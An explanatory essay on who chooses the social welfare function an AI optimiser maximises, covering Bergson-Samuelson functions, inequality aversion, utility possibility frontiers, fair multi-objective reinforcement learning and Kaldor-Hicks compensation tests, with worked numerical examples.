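# Who sets the social welfare function an AI system maximises, and whether distributional judgements can be avoided

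## What is a social welfare function, and why would an AI system need one?

A social welfare function is a rule that ranks outcomes for a group of people by how well each member fares. It belongs to welfare economics, the study of which policies or distributions of goods are better for a society. Governments face that question when they set taxes or divide a health budget. Designers of AI systems face it when a system's choices help some people but leave others worse off, as when software screens loan applicants or allots places on a school programme. A system that maximises "the welfare of everyone affected" has to combine gains and losses that fall on different people, so somebody has to make a distributional judgement, which is a decision about how much one person's gain counts against another person's loss.

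### Utility, efficiency and comparison

A social welfare function is built from utilities, numbers that represent how well each person fares in an outcome. Economists interpret these numbers as either ordinal or cardinal. If utility is ordinal, only the order of the numbers matters. If Ann prefers a house by the sea to a flat in town, 2 and 1 describe her preference as well as 2,000 and 1 do. If utility is cardinal, the sizes of the gaps matter too, so one of Ann's gains can be twice as large as another. Neither interpretation is enough to establish whether Ann is better off than Bob, or whether she gains more from a change than he loses. Those judgements are interpersonal comparisons, and they require some way to relate Ann's numbers to Bob's.

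Much of twentieth-century economics tried to do without distributional judgements. An outcome is Pareto-efficient (after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto) when no feasible change makes someone better off and no one worse off. To apply the test, an economist needs to know only what each person prefers, but a great many outcomes pass it. If two people both want more of a cake, an equal division is efficient, and so is giving the whole cake to either of them. Economists call the full set of best attainable combinations of utilities the utility possibility frontier. Under the related Pareto principle, any change that benefits some people and harms nobody is an improvement. Most public policies do harm somebody, however, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, the principle generally cannot be used to judge those. In *A Difficulty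 in the Concept of Social Welfare*, Arrow (1950) accepted earlier writers' conclusion that efficiency alone cannot guide social policy.

### Bergson and Samuelson's function

In 1938 the American economist Abram Bergson proposed to write the missing judgement down as a function. Paul Samuelson clarified and defended the idea in his *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947). Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, reconstruct it in steps. Start with any function that gives each allocation of goods a number, higher for better. Then require it to respect the Pareto principle: if everyone is as well satisfied in one allocation as in another, the two get the same number, and if someone gains while nobody loses, the number rises. Any function that meets the requirement can take the form

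W(u1, ..., un),

where u1 to un are the utilities of the n members of the group and W goes up whenever one of them goes up and the rest stay put.

The definition of a social welfare function, W, does not fix its shape. Samuelson wrote that "any possible opinion is admissible", and Fleurbaey and Mongin hold that this openness made the function useless for actual policy decisions. An engineer told to maximise social welfare is in much the same position, because the instruction requires a W but does not specify which one.

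Samuelson did not think that economics could fill the gap by itself, and he consistently held that welfare judgements must rest on ethical assumptions, as Backhouse, Baujard and Nishizawa (2021) document in *Individualism and Ethics*. He and Bergson also said that a complete ranking of outcomes requires judgements between persons, but insisted that their function used only ordinal utilities, which nobody can compare across people. Many later economists thought this was confused. Fleurbaey and Mongin argue that it is consistent, because the comparison need not be of utilities. Their example, adapted from one that Samuelson sketched in 1977, uses all the goods to be shared as a reference bundle. It finds the fraction of that bundle which each person would consider exactly as good as what he has, and ranks allocations by the smallest fraction. If Ann's share is worth 40 per cent of the bundle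 to her and Bob's is worth 30 per cent to him, a division that moves them to 35 and 34 per cent ranks higher, because 34 exceeds 30. The calculation uses only each person's own preferences, but somebody still has to choose the reference bundle and decide to rank by the smallest fraction, and those choices determine how much Ann's loss counts against Bob's gain.

Kenneth Arrow used the name "social welfare function" for something different, a rule that, like a constitution or a voting rule, turns everyone's rankings of the options into a ranking for the group. The rule has to work for every pattern of rankings people might hold. Samuelson illustrated the difference with a count. One person can rank three options in 13 ways if ties are allowed, so three people can produce 2,197 patterns. Arrow's rule must cover them all, while Bergson's function, on Samuelson's account, starts from the one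 pattern that actually holds. Arrow's impossibility theorem is about his kind of rule. Samuelson, in *Abram Bergson*, a memoir of his friend, complained that non-specialists mistook it for a disproof of the "quite different animal" that Bergson had described, and guessed that the confusion kept Bergson from winning a Nobel Prize. Fleurbaey and Mongin agree with Samuelson's conclusion but call the count a red herring, because Bergson's function is also available for any pattern. On their reading, the two camps differ over whether the group's ranking under one pattern has to be consistent with its ranking under another.

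### From the sum to the minimum

Applied work needs a definite formula, and one family of formulas covers most of the functions that come up in debates about AI. For positive utilities,

W = the sum over all people of u^(1−e) / (1−e),

with the sum of log u in its place when e = 1. The parameter e, which is zero or more, is the inequality aversion. Its effect is easiest to see in the welfare weight, the number by which a person's small gain is multiplied before the gains are added up. In this family the weight is 1/u^e. Compare someone at utility 1 with someone at utility 25. At e = 0 their gains weigh the same, at e = 1 the worse-off person's gain weighs 25 times as much, and at e = 2 it weighs 625 times as much.

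At e = 0 the formula is the sum of utilities, called the utilitarian or Benthamite function after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. At e = 1 it is the sum of the logarithms of utilities. Since a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, this ranks outcomes exactly as the product of everyone's utilities does. Economists call that product the Nash product, after the mathematician John Nash, who used it in the theory of bargaining. As e grows without limit, the weight on the worst-off person exceeds all the others by an ever larger factor, and the ranking approaches maximin, which depends only on the lowest utility. Maximin is often named after the philosopher John Rawls, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that his own principle applies to "primary goods" such as income and opportunities, not to utilities. Maximin ranks the distributions (1, 2, 5), (1, 3, 5) and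 (1, 3, 6) equally, even though each makes someone better off than the one before and no one worse off. A refinement called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on.

Functions with e above zero but short of the limit are prioritarian, because they give a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. In the view the philosopher Derek Parfit set out, this weight depends only on the recipient's own level of utility. Someone at utility 1 gets the same extra weight whether the neighbours are at 2 or at 200. The formula can therefore be a sum of separate terms, one for each person. An egalitarian who objects to inequality itself needs a function in which the terms interact, so this family of functions leaves out at least one serious view of distribution.

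Even a case with two people and two outcomes shows how much depends on e. In the first outcome, both people have utility 10. In the second, one has 25 and the other has 1. The Pareto principle cannot rank the two outcomes, since each is better for one of the people.

| e | Function | Score of (10, 10) | Score of (25, 1) | Ranks higher | Even split that ranks level with (25, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
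| 0 | Sum | 20 | 26 | (25, 1) | (13, 13) |
| 1 | Nash product | 100 | 25 | (10, 10) | (5, 5) |
| 2 | Minus the sum of 1/u | −0.2 | −1.04 | (10, 10) | (1.92, 1.92) |
| No limit | Minimum | 10 | 1 | (10, 10) | (1, 1) |

The last column expresses inequality aversion in units of welfare, using a method due to the economists Serge-Christophe Kolm and Anthony Atkinson. Someone who adopts the Nash product regards (25, 1) as no better than (5, 5), and would therefore give up 16 of the 26 units of total utility to get an equal spread. The ranking of the two outcomes flips at a value of e between 0.38 and 0.39, so a fairly mild aversion to inequality, far short of maximin, is enough to favour the equal outcome. Measuring the two people's utilities, however exactly, would not settle whether e should be above or below that value.

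The example also shows where interpersonal comparison enters. Suppose an analyst records the second person's utility on a scale twenty times finer, so that the outcomes become (10, 200) and (25, 20). Neither person's life has changed, but the sum now ranks the first outcome higher (210 to 45) and the minimum ranks the second higher (20 to 10), the reverse of their original rankings. The product still ranks the first outcome higher (2,000 to 500), but it depends on a different convention, where zero is set. Adding 100 to the second person's original scores reverses the product's ranking, with 1,100 for the first outcome and 2,525 for the second.

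A social welfare function can favour equal incomes even with no inequality aversion. If an extra pound adds less to a rich person's utility than to a poor person's, the plain sum of utilities already favours moving money from rich to poor. Suppose that utility is the square root of income. Incomes of 100 and 0 then yield a total utility of 10, while two incomes of 50 yield about 14. That result comes from a fact about how much people benefit from money, whereas the value of the inequality aversion parameter e is a judgement about whose utility should count for more. A designer who measures outcomes in money can easily confuse the two.

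One study offers some evidence about which part of the range ordinary people favour. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people in the United Kingdom to choose between life situations. Some choices were gambles over the participant's own life, and others were about how satisfaction would be spread across a society. Participants were more averse to inequality in the society than to risk in their own lives, and their aversion to inequality was not linked to their political views. The researchers also observe that the common practice of averaging life-satisfaction scores amounts to choosing the Benthamite end of the range, usually without saying so. The sample is small and the choices were hypothetical, so I would not estimate e from the result, but it is evidence against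 treating the plain average as uncontroversial.

### Why the question arises for AI

An optimiser is a program that searches for the option with the highest score. Scores are numbers, so for any two outcomes, either one scores higher or they tie. Economists call a ranking that covers every pair of outcomes complete. In *Social Welfare Orderings*, Boadway and Bruce (1984) call a complete and consistent ranking a "social welfare ordering", and a social welfare function is its numerical form. A committee comparing (10, 10) and (25, 1) can adjourn without agreeing, but a system that maximises a score ranks the two as soon as someone writes the score, even if the designer never considered that pair.

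AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to, but much of the work on it leaves open whose goals these are. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct from social alignment. A system is directly aligned when its goals match its operator's, whatever it does to third parties, and socially aligned when its goals match those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation model to keep people on a social network, and the model also increases political polarisation. If this dismays him, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the model too narrow a goal. If he learns of it and carries on, the model is doing what he wants, but social alignment has failed. Social alignment differs from direct alignment by taking account of externalities, which are effects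 on people who never agreed to them and get no compensation.

Korinek and Balwit describe full success as an ideal in which society has a complete ranking of all the relevant choices and operates the system itself. They name social welfare functions as the natural tool, citing the Benthamite sum and the Rawlsian minimum. They think the tool will also appeal to developers, who are used to maximising utility functions, but warn that in practice society often has no complete ranking to supply. A kind operator does not solve this problem, because someone who cares about every affected person equally still has to choose between (10, 10) and (25, 1). Korinek and Balwit add that an altruist who misjudges what society wants becomes a dictator.

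Even systems that nobody describes in terms of welfare involve this choice. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, write social welfare as an average of individual utilities, each multiplied by a weight that a "social planner" picks. Setting every weight to 1 is also a choice. They then show that the usual goal of training a classifier, to get as many predictions right as possible, has exactly this form, with equal weights and each person's utility set to 1 if the prediction about them is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The algebra is sound, but a correct prediction may not benefit the person it concerns. An applicant whom a lender correctly predicts to default, for example, gets no loan. In one of Rosenfeld and Xu's own examples, a school trains a model to predict which pupils will pass an exam if they receive extra help, and uses the predictions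 to decide who gets that help. The model maximises the number of successes without taking account of who the successful pupils are or how much passing would be worth to each of them.

Anyone who builds or governs such systems faces three questions. The first is whether they can avoid the distributional judgement, perhaps by settling for efficiency, asking whether the winners could compensate the losers, deriving the function from axioms, or acting only where people agree. If they can't, the second is how they make it in practice, openly or through a default such as equal weights. The third is who should make it: the developer, the operator, the people affected, or a public body that answers to them.

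## Can the utility possibility frontier settle the choice?

A designer could work out everything a system might achieve for the people it affects and discard the wasteful options. What remains is the utility possibility frontier. If the frontier were a single point, the designer could avoid a distributional judgement, because nobody would have to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. But when two people both want more of the same scarce thing, the frontier is a curve, and somebody has to choose a point on it.

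### How economists build the frontier

Each feasible allocation of goods between two people corresponds to a point on a graph with one person's utility on each axis. These points fill a region, and the utility possibility frontier is its upper edge, where one person can gain only if the other loses.

The French economist Maurice Allais introduced this edge in 1943 as the "surface de rendement maximum" (surface of maximum yield), according to *The Paretian System*, part of an online history of economic thought. Samuelson came to the idea independently, hinting at it in his *Foundations* (1947) and drawing the curve in *Evaluation of Real National Income* (1950). Many undergraduates still learn the version that Francis Bator published a few years later (Sundstrom, 2018, *Francis Bator, RIP*).

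Bator (1957), in *The Simple Analytics of Welfare Maximization*, imagines an economy that turns land and labour into fruit and nuts for two people, X and Y. He first finds the outputs at which the economy cannot grow more fruit without growing fewer nuts. He then takes one such output and considers every way of dividing it between X and Y. He discards the divisions where a swap would benefit one person without harming the other, and plots the utilities from the rest as a curve. Each output has its own curve, and the utility possibility frontier is the outer edge of all the curves.

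An economy can produce efficiently and divide its output efficiently, yet still fall short of that outer edge. Suppose it could grow two more pieces of fruit by giving up one nut, while X and Y would each accept one piece of fruit in place of one nut. If Y gives up a nut and receives one of the two new pieces of fruit, both people are as satisfied as before, and one piece is left over.

Bator points out that infinitely many efficient combinations remain. Efficiency cannot establish whether a welfare function under which Robinson Crusoe gets plenty and Friday little is better than one under which the reverse holds. To reach a single best point, Bator adds a Bergson-Samuelson social welfare function, which he calls "intrinsically ascientific" because it expresses an ethical view.

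### A hundred hours of help

Suppose an AI system has 100 hours of tutoring to divide between two pupils, A and B. If A gets x hours and B gets the rest, their utilities are

uA = 2√x and uB = √(100 − x).

Each extra hour helps a pupil less than the one before. If we assume for now that the two utility scales are comparable, A gets twice as much utility as B from the same number of hours. Giving A another hour means taking one from B, so every split that uses all 100 hours is efficient. On a graph, these splits form a quarter of an ellipse from (20, 0), where A gets every hour, to (0, 10), where B does.

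The slope of this curve is a rate of exchange between the two pupils' utilities. One more hour for A raises A's utility by about 1/√x and lowers B's by about 1/(2√(100 − x)), so B's loss for each unit that A gains is √x / (2√(100 − x)). This loss is small when A has few hours and rises without limit as A's share approaches 100.

| Function | Hours for A | uA | uB | B's loss per unit gained by A |
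|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 80 | 17.9 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Nash product | 50 | 14.1 | 7.1 | 0.5 |
| Minimum | 20 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 0.25 |

The sum is highest when A gets 80 hours, where A's gain from another hour equals B's loss. The Nash product is 2√(x(100 − x)), which peaks when the hours are split equally. The minimum is highest where the two utilities are equal, and A needs only 20 hours to reach that point because A benefits more from each hour. Intermediate degrees of inequality aversion give allocations between these. In the family of functions with parameter e, e = 0.5 gives A about 61 hours and e = 2 gives A about 39. People who agreed on every fact about the pupils could therefore still disagree about who should get 60 of the 100 hours.

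Boadway and Bruce describe the optimum for smooth functions as a point where the frontier, which represents what is possible, has the same slope as a contour of the social welfare function. A contour is a line that joins combinations of utilities with the same score. Its slope is the loss to B that would exactly offset a unit gained by A in that score, and no fact about tutoring determines it.

### Weights that reach each point

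A designer who wants to avoid choosing among the sum, the product and the minimum might keep to the sum and attach welfare weights to it. That only moves the choice into the weights. If B's utility counts w times in the sum and A's counts once, the best split gives A

x = 400 / (4 + w²) hours.

Counting B's utility once gives A 80 hours, counting it twice gives 50, and counting it four times gives 20. The weighted sum can therefore reproduce the Nash product and maximin splits in this case, along with many others. A system that gave A 99 hours would act as if a gain to B counted about a fifth as much as an equal gain to A, even if no one had written that weight down.

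*Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) sets out this connection between efficient points and weights for any group whose set of attainable utilities is closed and convex. A closed set includes its own edge. In a convex set, every combination of utilities on the straight line between two attainable combinations is also attainable. Every efficient point in a set that meets both conditions maximises some weighted sum of utilities with no negative weights.

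A plan that maximises a weighted sum of utilities can be inefficient if someone's weight is zero. Suppose A could use at most 60 hours and B's utility had no weight. Giving A 60 hours and wasting the other 40 would then score as high as any other plan, although B could have used them. If everyone's weight is above zero, any plan that maximises the sum is efficient, but no set of positive weights selects certain efficient points. In the tutoring example, these are the two ends of the curve, where one pupil gets all the hours.

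Che and colleagues close the gap with a procedure in rounds. The planner maximises one weighted sum, keeps the points that tie for first place, maximises a second weighted sum among those, and so on. In the last round, everyone's weight must be above zero. A point is efficient if and only if it can survive such a sequence. The theorem identifies the weights that fit a given choice, but it gives no reason to prefer one set of weights to another.

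The need for convexity is the more important limit in practice. If a system has only three available plans, with utilities of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), all three are efficient. But no weighted sum ranks (4, 4) first. With weights that sum to one, it scores 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5. A designer who searched for efficient plans by trying every set of weights would therefore never find (4, 4), even though the Nash product and maximin both rank it first.

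A coin toss between the first two plans gives each person an expected utility of 5, which is better for both than (4, 4). Allowing such lotteries makes the set of expected utilities convex. But after the toss one person has a utility of 10 and the other has 0, so someone has to decide whether fairness concerns people's chances or their outcomes.

### The units of utility

The tutoring example depends on units, as did the earlier choice between (10, 10) and (25, 1). If an analyst records B's utility in units a quarter of the size, so that uB becomes 4√(100 − x), the same splits are efficient, but the results for the two functions are reversed: the sum is now highest when A gets 20 hours, and the minimum is highest when A gets 80.

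Maximising the Nash product still gives A 50 hours, because the change multiplies every product by four. The product does depend on the zero of each person's scale, which bargaining theory sets at what that person would get without an agreement.

In a sum, multiplying B's utility by four has the same effect as giving B a weight of four. The instruction to "weigh everyone equally" therefore has no definite meaning until someone fixes the units. If the analyst had doubled B's numbers instead, A and B would get the same utility from the same number of hours, and the sum, the product and the minimum would all recommend 50. Their recommendations differ in this example only because A is said to get twice as much out of tutoring as B, which is an interpersonal comparison.

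Some relabellings also change the shape of the curve. If utility is ordinal, squaring every number is harmless because it keeps each person's options in the same order. The squared utilities here are 4x and 100 − x, which lie on a straight line, and their sum is highest when A gets all 100 hours. *The Paretian System* makes the general point that the frontier must slope downwards but need not bow outwards, and that the familiar bowed shape requires cardinal, comparable utilities. The same caution applies to Che and colleagues' theorem when only ordinal information is available, because relabelling can make a convex set of utilities non-convex.

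### What the frontier does settle

The frontier is still useful because it rules out dominated options, meaning those for which some alternative is better for at least one person and worse for no one. If the system gives each pupil 45 hours and leaves ten idle, an even split of all 100 hours is better for both, and every social welfare function that respects the Pareto principle ranks it higher.

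It does not follow that every efficient option is better than every wasteful one, and Bator calls that claim indefensible. The wasteful plan of 45 hours each yields utilities of about 13.4 and 6.7, while the efficient plan that gives A everything yields 20 and 0. The wasteful plan has the higher sum (20.1 against 20), product (90 against 0) and minimum (6.7 against 0). Checking a system's output for efficiency would still reject the wasteful plan and pass the efficient one.

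The frontier also shows how much utility one person loses when the other gains. Moving from 80 hours for A to 50 means A loses 3.7 units of utility and B gains 2.6. Moving from 50 to 20 means A loses 5.2 units and B gains only 1.9. Someone unsure about inequality aversion in the abstract may still have a firm view about whether the second move is worth making. These trade-offs are still subject to the problem of units, but the designer can also state them in hours, grades or money, which people can inspect without a common scale of utility.

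When the frontier has a sharp corner, it nearly settles the choice. In a modified version of the example, each pupil gets one unit of utility from each of the first 50 hours and only a twentieth of a unit from each hour after that. At the even split, giving either pupil one more hour would take 20 times as much utility from the other as it added. The even split therefore maximises the weighted sum for every ratio of weights between 1 to 20 and 20 to 1. It also maximises the plain sum and the Nash product, and it is the maximin choice, so people with very different ethical views could agree on it.

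Maximin can still select a point away from the corner if the units of utility change. If B's utility is multiplied by four, the even split gives A 50 and B 200. Under maximin, A then gets about 37 more hours, which cuts B's utility to about 52 and raises A's by less than 2. A corner therefore settles the choice only for social welfare functions that rank it above the result of such a trade.

### Whose utilities, and which transfers

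A designer must decide whose utilities count before drawing the frontier. If only A counts, the frontier is a single point, with all 100 hours for A, and the designer has already made the distributional judgement by leaving B out. Apart from ties, counting more people never removes an option from the efficient set, and it often adds new ones. Suppose each hour of tutoring disturbs a neighbour, C, with noise. Leaving ten hours idle was a dominated option when only A and B counted, but it is efficient once C counts too, because any plan that uses those hours makes C worse off. The more people a system affects, the fewer options efficiency is likely to rule out.

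Efficiency itself also rests on an ethical assumption. Bator notes that an efficient outcome is best only for social welfare functions in which people's own preferences count positively. Someone who thinks an AI system should sometimes overrule what its users want would reject that restriction.

The frontier also depends on which transfers are possible. The textbook construction assumes that a planner can move goods or income between people without changing how they behave. Economists call such taxes lump-sum, because people can't change what they owe by acting differently. *Optimality and Comparability*, a chapter from a textbook on public economics, explains why a planner usually cannot tailor them to each person. The ideal tax depends on people's tastes and abilities, which the planner cannot observe and which people who understand the scheme have reason to misreport.

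The chapter illustrates this with an example by the economist James Mirrlees. Half of a population has high ability, half has low ability, and everyone has the same preferences over consumption and work. A government that could see ability and wanted to maximise the sum of utilities would give both groups the same consumption and have the abler group work harder, leaving the abler workers worse off than the others. If the government can see only incomes, the abler workers can earn as little as the less able and collect the transfer meant for that group. The government therefore cannot reach the ideal point, which would be on the frontier if it knew everyone's ability.

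The tutoring system would have the same problem if it relied on pupils' reports. B could get more hours by exaggerating how much each hour helps if the system maximises the sum, or by understating it if the system uses maximin. The frontier a real allocator can reach therefore depends on what it can verify as well as how many hours it has. A change of policy can also replace one frontier with another that crosses it, so that neither is better at every point.

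### Multi-objective reinforcement learning

Machine learning researchers now compute approximate frontiers for systems far more complicated than a timetable. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation to collect a high total reward. The rule it learns is called a policy. The reward is normally one number, but multi-objective reinforcement learning uses a list of numbers, one for each objective. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) point out in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that such lists order policies only partially, since one policy may do better on the first objective and worse on the second. Researchers can choose the trade-off in advance and train a single policy, or train a set of policies and let someone choose later.

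Much current work takes the second course because the preferred trade-off is hard to know in advance. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that should move fast when energy is plentiful and carefully when it is scarce. *PA2D-MORL* (2026) describes a method that improves many policies in parallel, each towards a different trade-off, until together they approximate the frontier. Human users then choose among the policies.

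A robot's owner who trades speed against energy use is balancing two of their own aims, so no distributional judgement is involved. Using the same algorithms involves such a judgement when each objective represents a different person or group.

Many of these methods use the same link between efficient points and weights. They compute a "convex coverage set", which contains the policies that are best for at least one set of weights, because, according to Siddique and colleagues, the full set of efficient policies is impractical to compute for large problems. A coverage set can miss options like (4, 4) in the three-plan example, unless the program may also choose at random.

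Some researchers narrow the set of policies before anyone chooses from it. Siddique and colleagues train each policy on a welfare function that ranks people from worst-off to best-off and gives the largest weight to the worst-off. In the original tutoring example, such a function gives A 50 hours if the worse-off pupil's weight is twice the other's, and 20 hours if it is at least four times the other's. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (2024) instead lets decision-makers set a parameter between 0 and 1. The strictest setting removes a policy if another does at least as well for the worst-off person, for the two worst-off combined, and so on, and does better in at least one of these comparisons. For the two pupils, this would rule out giving A fewer than 20 or more than 80 hours, and leave every option in between.

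Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, deal most directly with the choice that the frontier leaves open. They object that a set of efficient policies leaves decision-makers "without clear guidance on how to weigh the trade-offs". They propose instead a small portfolio of policies that covers a family of social welfare functions, from the average through the Nash product to the minimum. This family ranks outcomes in the same way as the one with inequality aversion e, but its parameter is p, which equals 1 − e.

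Their algorithm starts close to the minimum and finds the best policy there. It then searches for the furthest point towards the average where that policy still achieves a set share, say 90 per cent, of the best possible score. It finds a new best policy at that point and repeats the process until it reaches the average.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on two simulated problems and on data from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends mothers automated voice messages about health. ARMMAN's health workers can also telephone a limited number of women each week, and a policy determines whom they call. The researchers gave the program several reward functions, each favouring a different social group, and compared policies from a fixed set trained beforehand. A single policy achieved at least 92 per cent of the best available score for every function in the family they checked, and two policies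 achieved 98 per cent. In a simulation of aid after a natural disaster, one policy achieved at least 71 per cent and two achieved at least 90 per cent.

The health result resembles a frontier with a corner, where widely differing ethical views lead to nearly the same score. It holds only for social welfare functions that treat the reward functions symmetrically, so someone must already have decided which groups get a reward function and on what scale. Policies with similar scores can also treat groups differently. Kim and colleagues plotted a portfolio of three policies for the same programme. Each distributed its benefits differently across age and education groups, and ARMMAN's staff could put only one into use.

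The method also requires choosing how to handle chance. One can score each possible course of events and average the scores, or average each person's rewards and score the averages. If the function is the minimum, the coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) scores 0 under the first approach and 5 under the second. Kim and colleagues suggest the first when a single run matters most and the second when the policy will run many times and rewards accumulate. They used the second for the health calls, so the score depends on what each woman can expect, not on what happens to her.

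## Can a compensation test or an efficiency-first rule avoid the judgement?

A designer has to choose among the many efficient options on the frontier. Economists faced the same choice in public policy in the 1930s, and some hoped to avoid a distributional judgement by asking whether the people who gain from a change could compensate those who lose.

### Robbins's challenge and the test of 1939

In 1932 the British economist Lionel Robbins argued that comparisons of satisfaction between people have no place in economic science. Scarantino's *On the Role of Values in Economic Science* explains his reasoning that no test can measure A's satisfaction against B's. People make such comparisons every day, but Robbins considered them conventions because they vary so much across times and places. A popular argument held that moving money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction. Robbins replied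 that a rich person might get more out of an extra pound than a poor person would, and that nobody could prove otherwise. He still wanted economists to think about ethics, but he did not consider their ethical views part of economic science, just as a botanist's views on how to lay out a garden are not part of botany.

Roy Harrod objected in 1938 that economists could not advise on any policy if they were barred from comparing different people's utility. One of his examples was the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, the British tariffs on imported grain. Repeal made bread cheaper but reduced landowners' income. An economist who may not compare bread buyers' gains with landowners' losses cannot recommend even that reform and is, in Harrod's words, "completely stultified". *The Paretian System* records Robbins's reply, decades later, that he would defend repeal because it brought wider markets and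 greater liberty of choice. This defence does not compare people's utility, but it places a value on liberty that a landowner could dispute.

In 1939, Nicholas Kaldor argued that an economist had grounds to recommend repealing the Corn Laws if the government could restore every landowner's former income and still leave everyone else better off. Whether the landowners should actually get the money was "a political question", he wrote in a passage quoted in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law.

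Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, adopted Kaldor's compensation test. He compared the economist's task to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. Economists could substitute a thermometer of their own, but that would impose their own idea of what is good for society. They could average the readings, but an average needs weights, and equal weights are "just one possible system of weights". Kaldor's test seemed to need no weights. In Hicks's own version, a change passes if the losers could not afford to pay the winners to give it up.

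The compensation test cannot rank two points on the same frontier, because moving between them is a pure transfer. Suppose pupil A has 80 of the 100 hours of tutoring and B has 20. Moving 30 hours to B would pass only if B could fully compensate A and still be better off, but compensating A would take all 30 hours. The test applies only to changes that alter what is possible, such as a new technology or trade policy.

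### Reversals and cycles

Even there, the test can give contradictory results. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that each of two policies can pass the test as a replacement for the other. In this example, each pair gives the utilities of A and B.

| Policy | Outcome without compensation | Outcome after a possible redistribution |
|---|---|---|
| P | (8, 4) | (3, 9) |
| Q | (2, 8) | (9, 5) |

A switch from P to Q hurts A. But redistribution under Q could produce (9, 5), which is better for both people than P's (8, 4), so the switch passes the test. The switch back to P also passes, because redistribution under P could produce (3, 9), which is better for both than Q's (2, 8). Rescaling the utilities would not change this result, since it depends only on the order of each person's numbers.

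Interfluidity's 2014 blog post *Welfare economics* illustrates how this can happen. One man distils bourbon but prefers wine, and another makes wine but prefers bourbon. The distiller does well if the land grows corn for bourbon, and the winemaker does well if the authorities rezone it for vineyards. Yet each man's product would give the most satisfaction if the other man were rich enough to buy it. So which use of the land creates more value depends on how wealth is divided between the two men.

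Scitovsky proposed a double test, which counts a change as an improvement only if it passes the compensation test and the reverse change fails it. This test leaves P and Q unranked. Gorman (1955), in *The Intransitivity of Certain Criteria Used in Welfare Economics*, proved that the double test can still rank three or more policies inconsistently.

| Policy | Outcome without compensation | Outcome after redistribution | Policy it beats |
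|---|---|---|---|
| R | (8, 2) | (3, 10) | T |
| S | (6, 7) | (9, 3) | R |
| T | (2, 9) | (7, 8) | S |

S beats R because (9, 3) is better for both people than (8, 2), while no outcome available under R is better for both than (6, 7). T beats S and R beats T in the same way. A program that adopted every change that passed the double test would cycle endlessly from R to S to T and back to R.

In 1950, Samuelson proposed comparing everything each policy makes possible, so that one policy is better only if its whole utility possibility frontier lies outside the other's. Neither P nor Q meets this condition because their frontiers cross, with P's further out where B does well and Q's further out where A does. *On the difficulty of combining actual and potential criteria for an increase* (Gravel, 2001) shows that the compensation tests avoid inconsistent chains, and Samuelson's criterion avoids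 clashes with the Pareto principle, if and only if the frontiers being compared do not cross.

But if frontiers never cross, they can serve as the contours of a social welfare function. The tutoring example shows what that function would be. With H hours to divide, every efficient split satisfies

uA²/4 + uB² = H,

so a test that compares whole frontiers ranks policies by the total number of hours. It ranks 101 hours that all go to A above 100 hours that the pupils share equally, although B's utility falls from 7.1 to zero. An hour counts the same whoever gets it, and that is a distributional judgement. Walter Bossert drew the general conclusion in 1996: a Kaldor test that is consistent already embodies a social welfare ordering.

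Just, Schmitz and Zerbe (2012), in *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis*, argue that the paradoxes matter little in practice. When production possibilities stay fixed, they say, reversals occur only with inferior goods, which people buy less of as they grow richer. When production possibilities change, reversals require the old and new production frontiers to cross, which they consider a short-sighted description of real cases. Interfluidity argues instead that trouble becomes more likely as the number of people and goods grows. The disagreement is partly about scale. A new footbridge barely moves the prices of other goods, so a reversal is unlikely. A system that sets prices or wages across a whole market could change both what people produce and who can afford it, which is how the reversal arises in the bourbon and wine example.

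### The weights inside a sum of money

Analysts usually apply the compensation test by adding up sums of money rather than by drawing frontiers. They total the most that each winner could pay after the change without ending up worse off than before, then subtract the least that each loser would need to receive to be as well off as before. If the result is positive, the change passes.

Suppose a change gives 120 dollars to someone with an income of 100,000 dollars and takes 100 dollars from someone with an income of 10,000. The change passes a compensation test because the richer person could repay the 100 dollars and still gain 20. But if each person's utility is the natural logarithm of their income, the richer person gains about 0.0012 and the poorer person loses about 0.0101. The loss is roughly eight times the gain, so the change lowers even the unweighted sum of utilities.

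Hendren (2020) points out in *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights* that adding up money is mathematically equivalent to using a social welfare function that gives a dollar the same weight at every income. In this example an extra dollar adds ten times as much utility for the poorer person, so weighting dollars equally gives the richer person's utility ten times the weight of the poorer person's. Hicks rejected averaging because nothing justified one set of weights over another, and he complained that his predecessors ignored what money is worth to rich and poor. His objection applies equally to the money version of his own test.

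Adding up people's money gains and losses can also be less consistent than the original test. Robin Boadway found in 1974 that when two efficient outcomes divide the same goods differently and have different prices, the sum can be positive for moves in both directions. Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson later showed that this is the usual result when relative prices change and people substitute one good for another. According to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, the sum avoids this problem in special cases, such as when there is only one good or relative prices stay fixed. Cost-benefit studies normally assume fixed relative prices.

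Consistency would not make the test fair, however. The basic objection, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the losers are worse off if the winners don't compensate them. If the winners do, everyone gains and the Pareto principle is enough to recommend the change. The test also tends to favour the rich, who can offer more for whatever they want.

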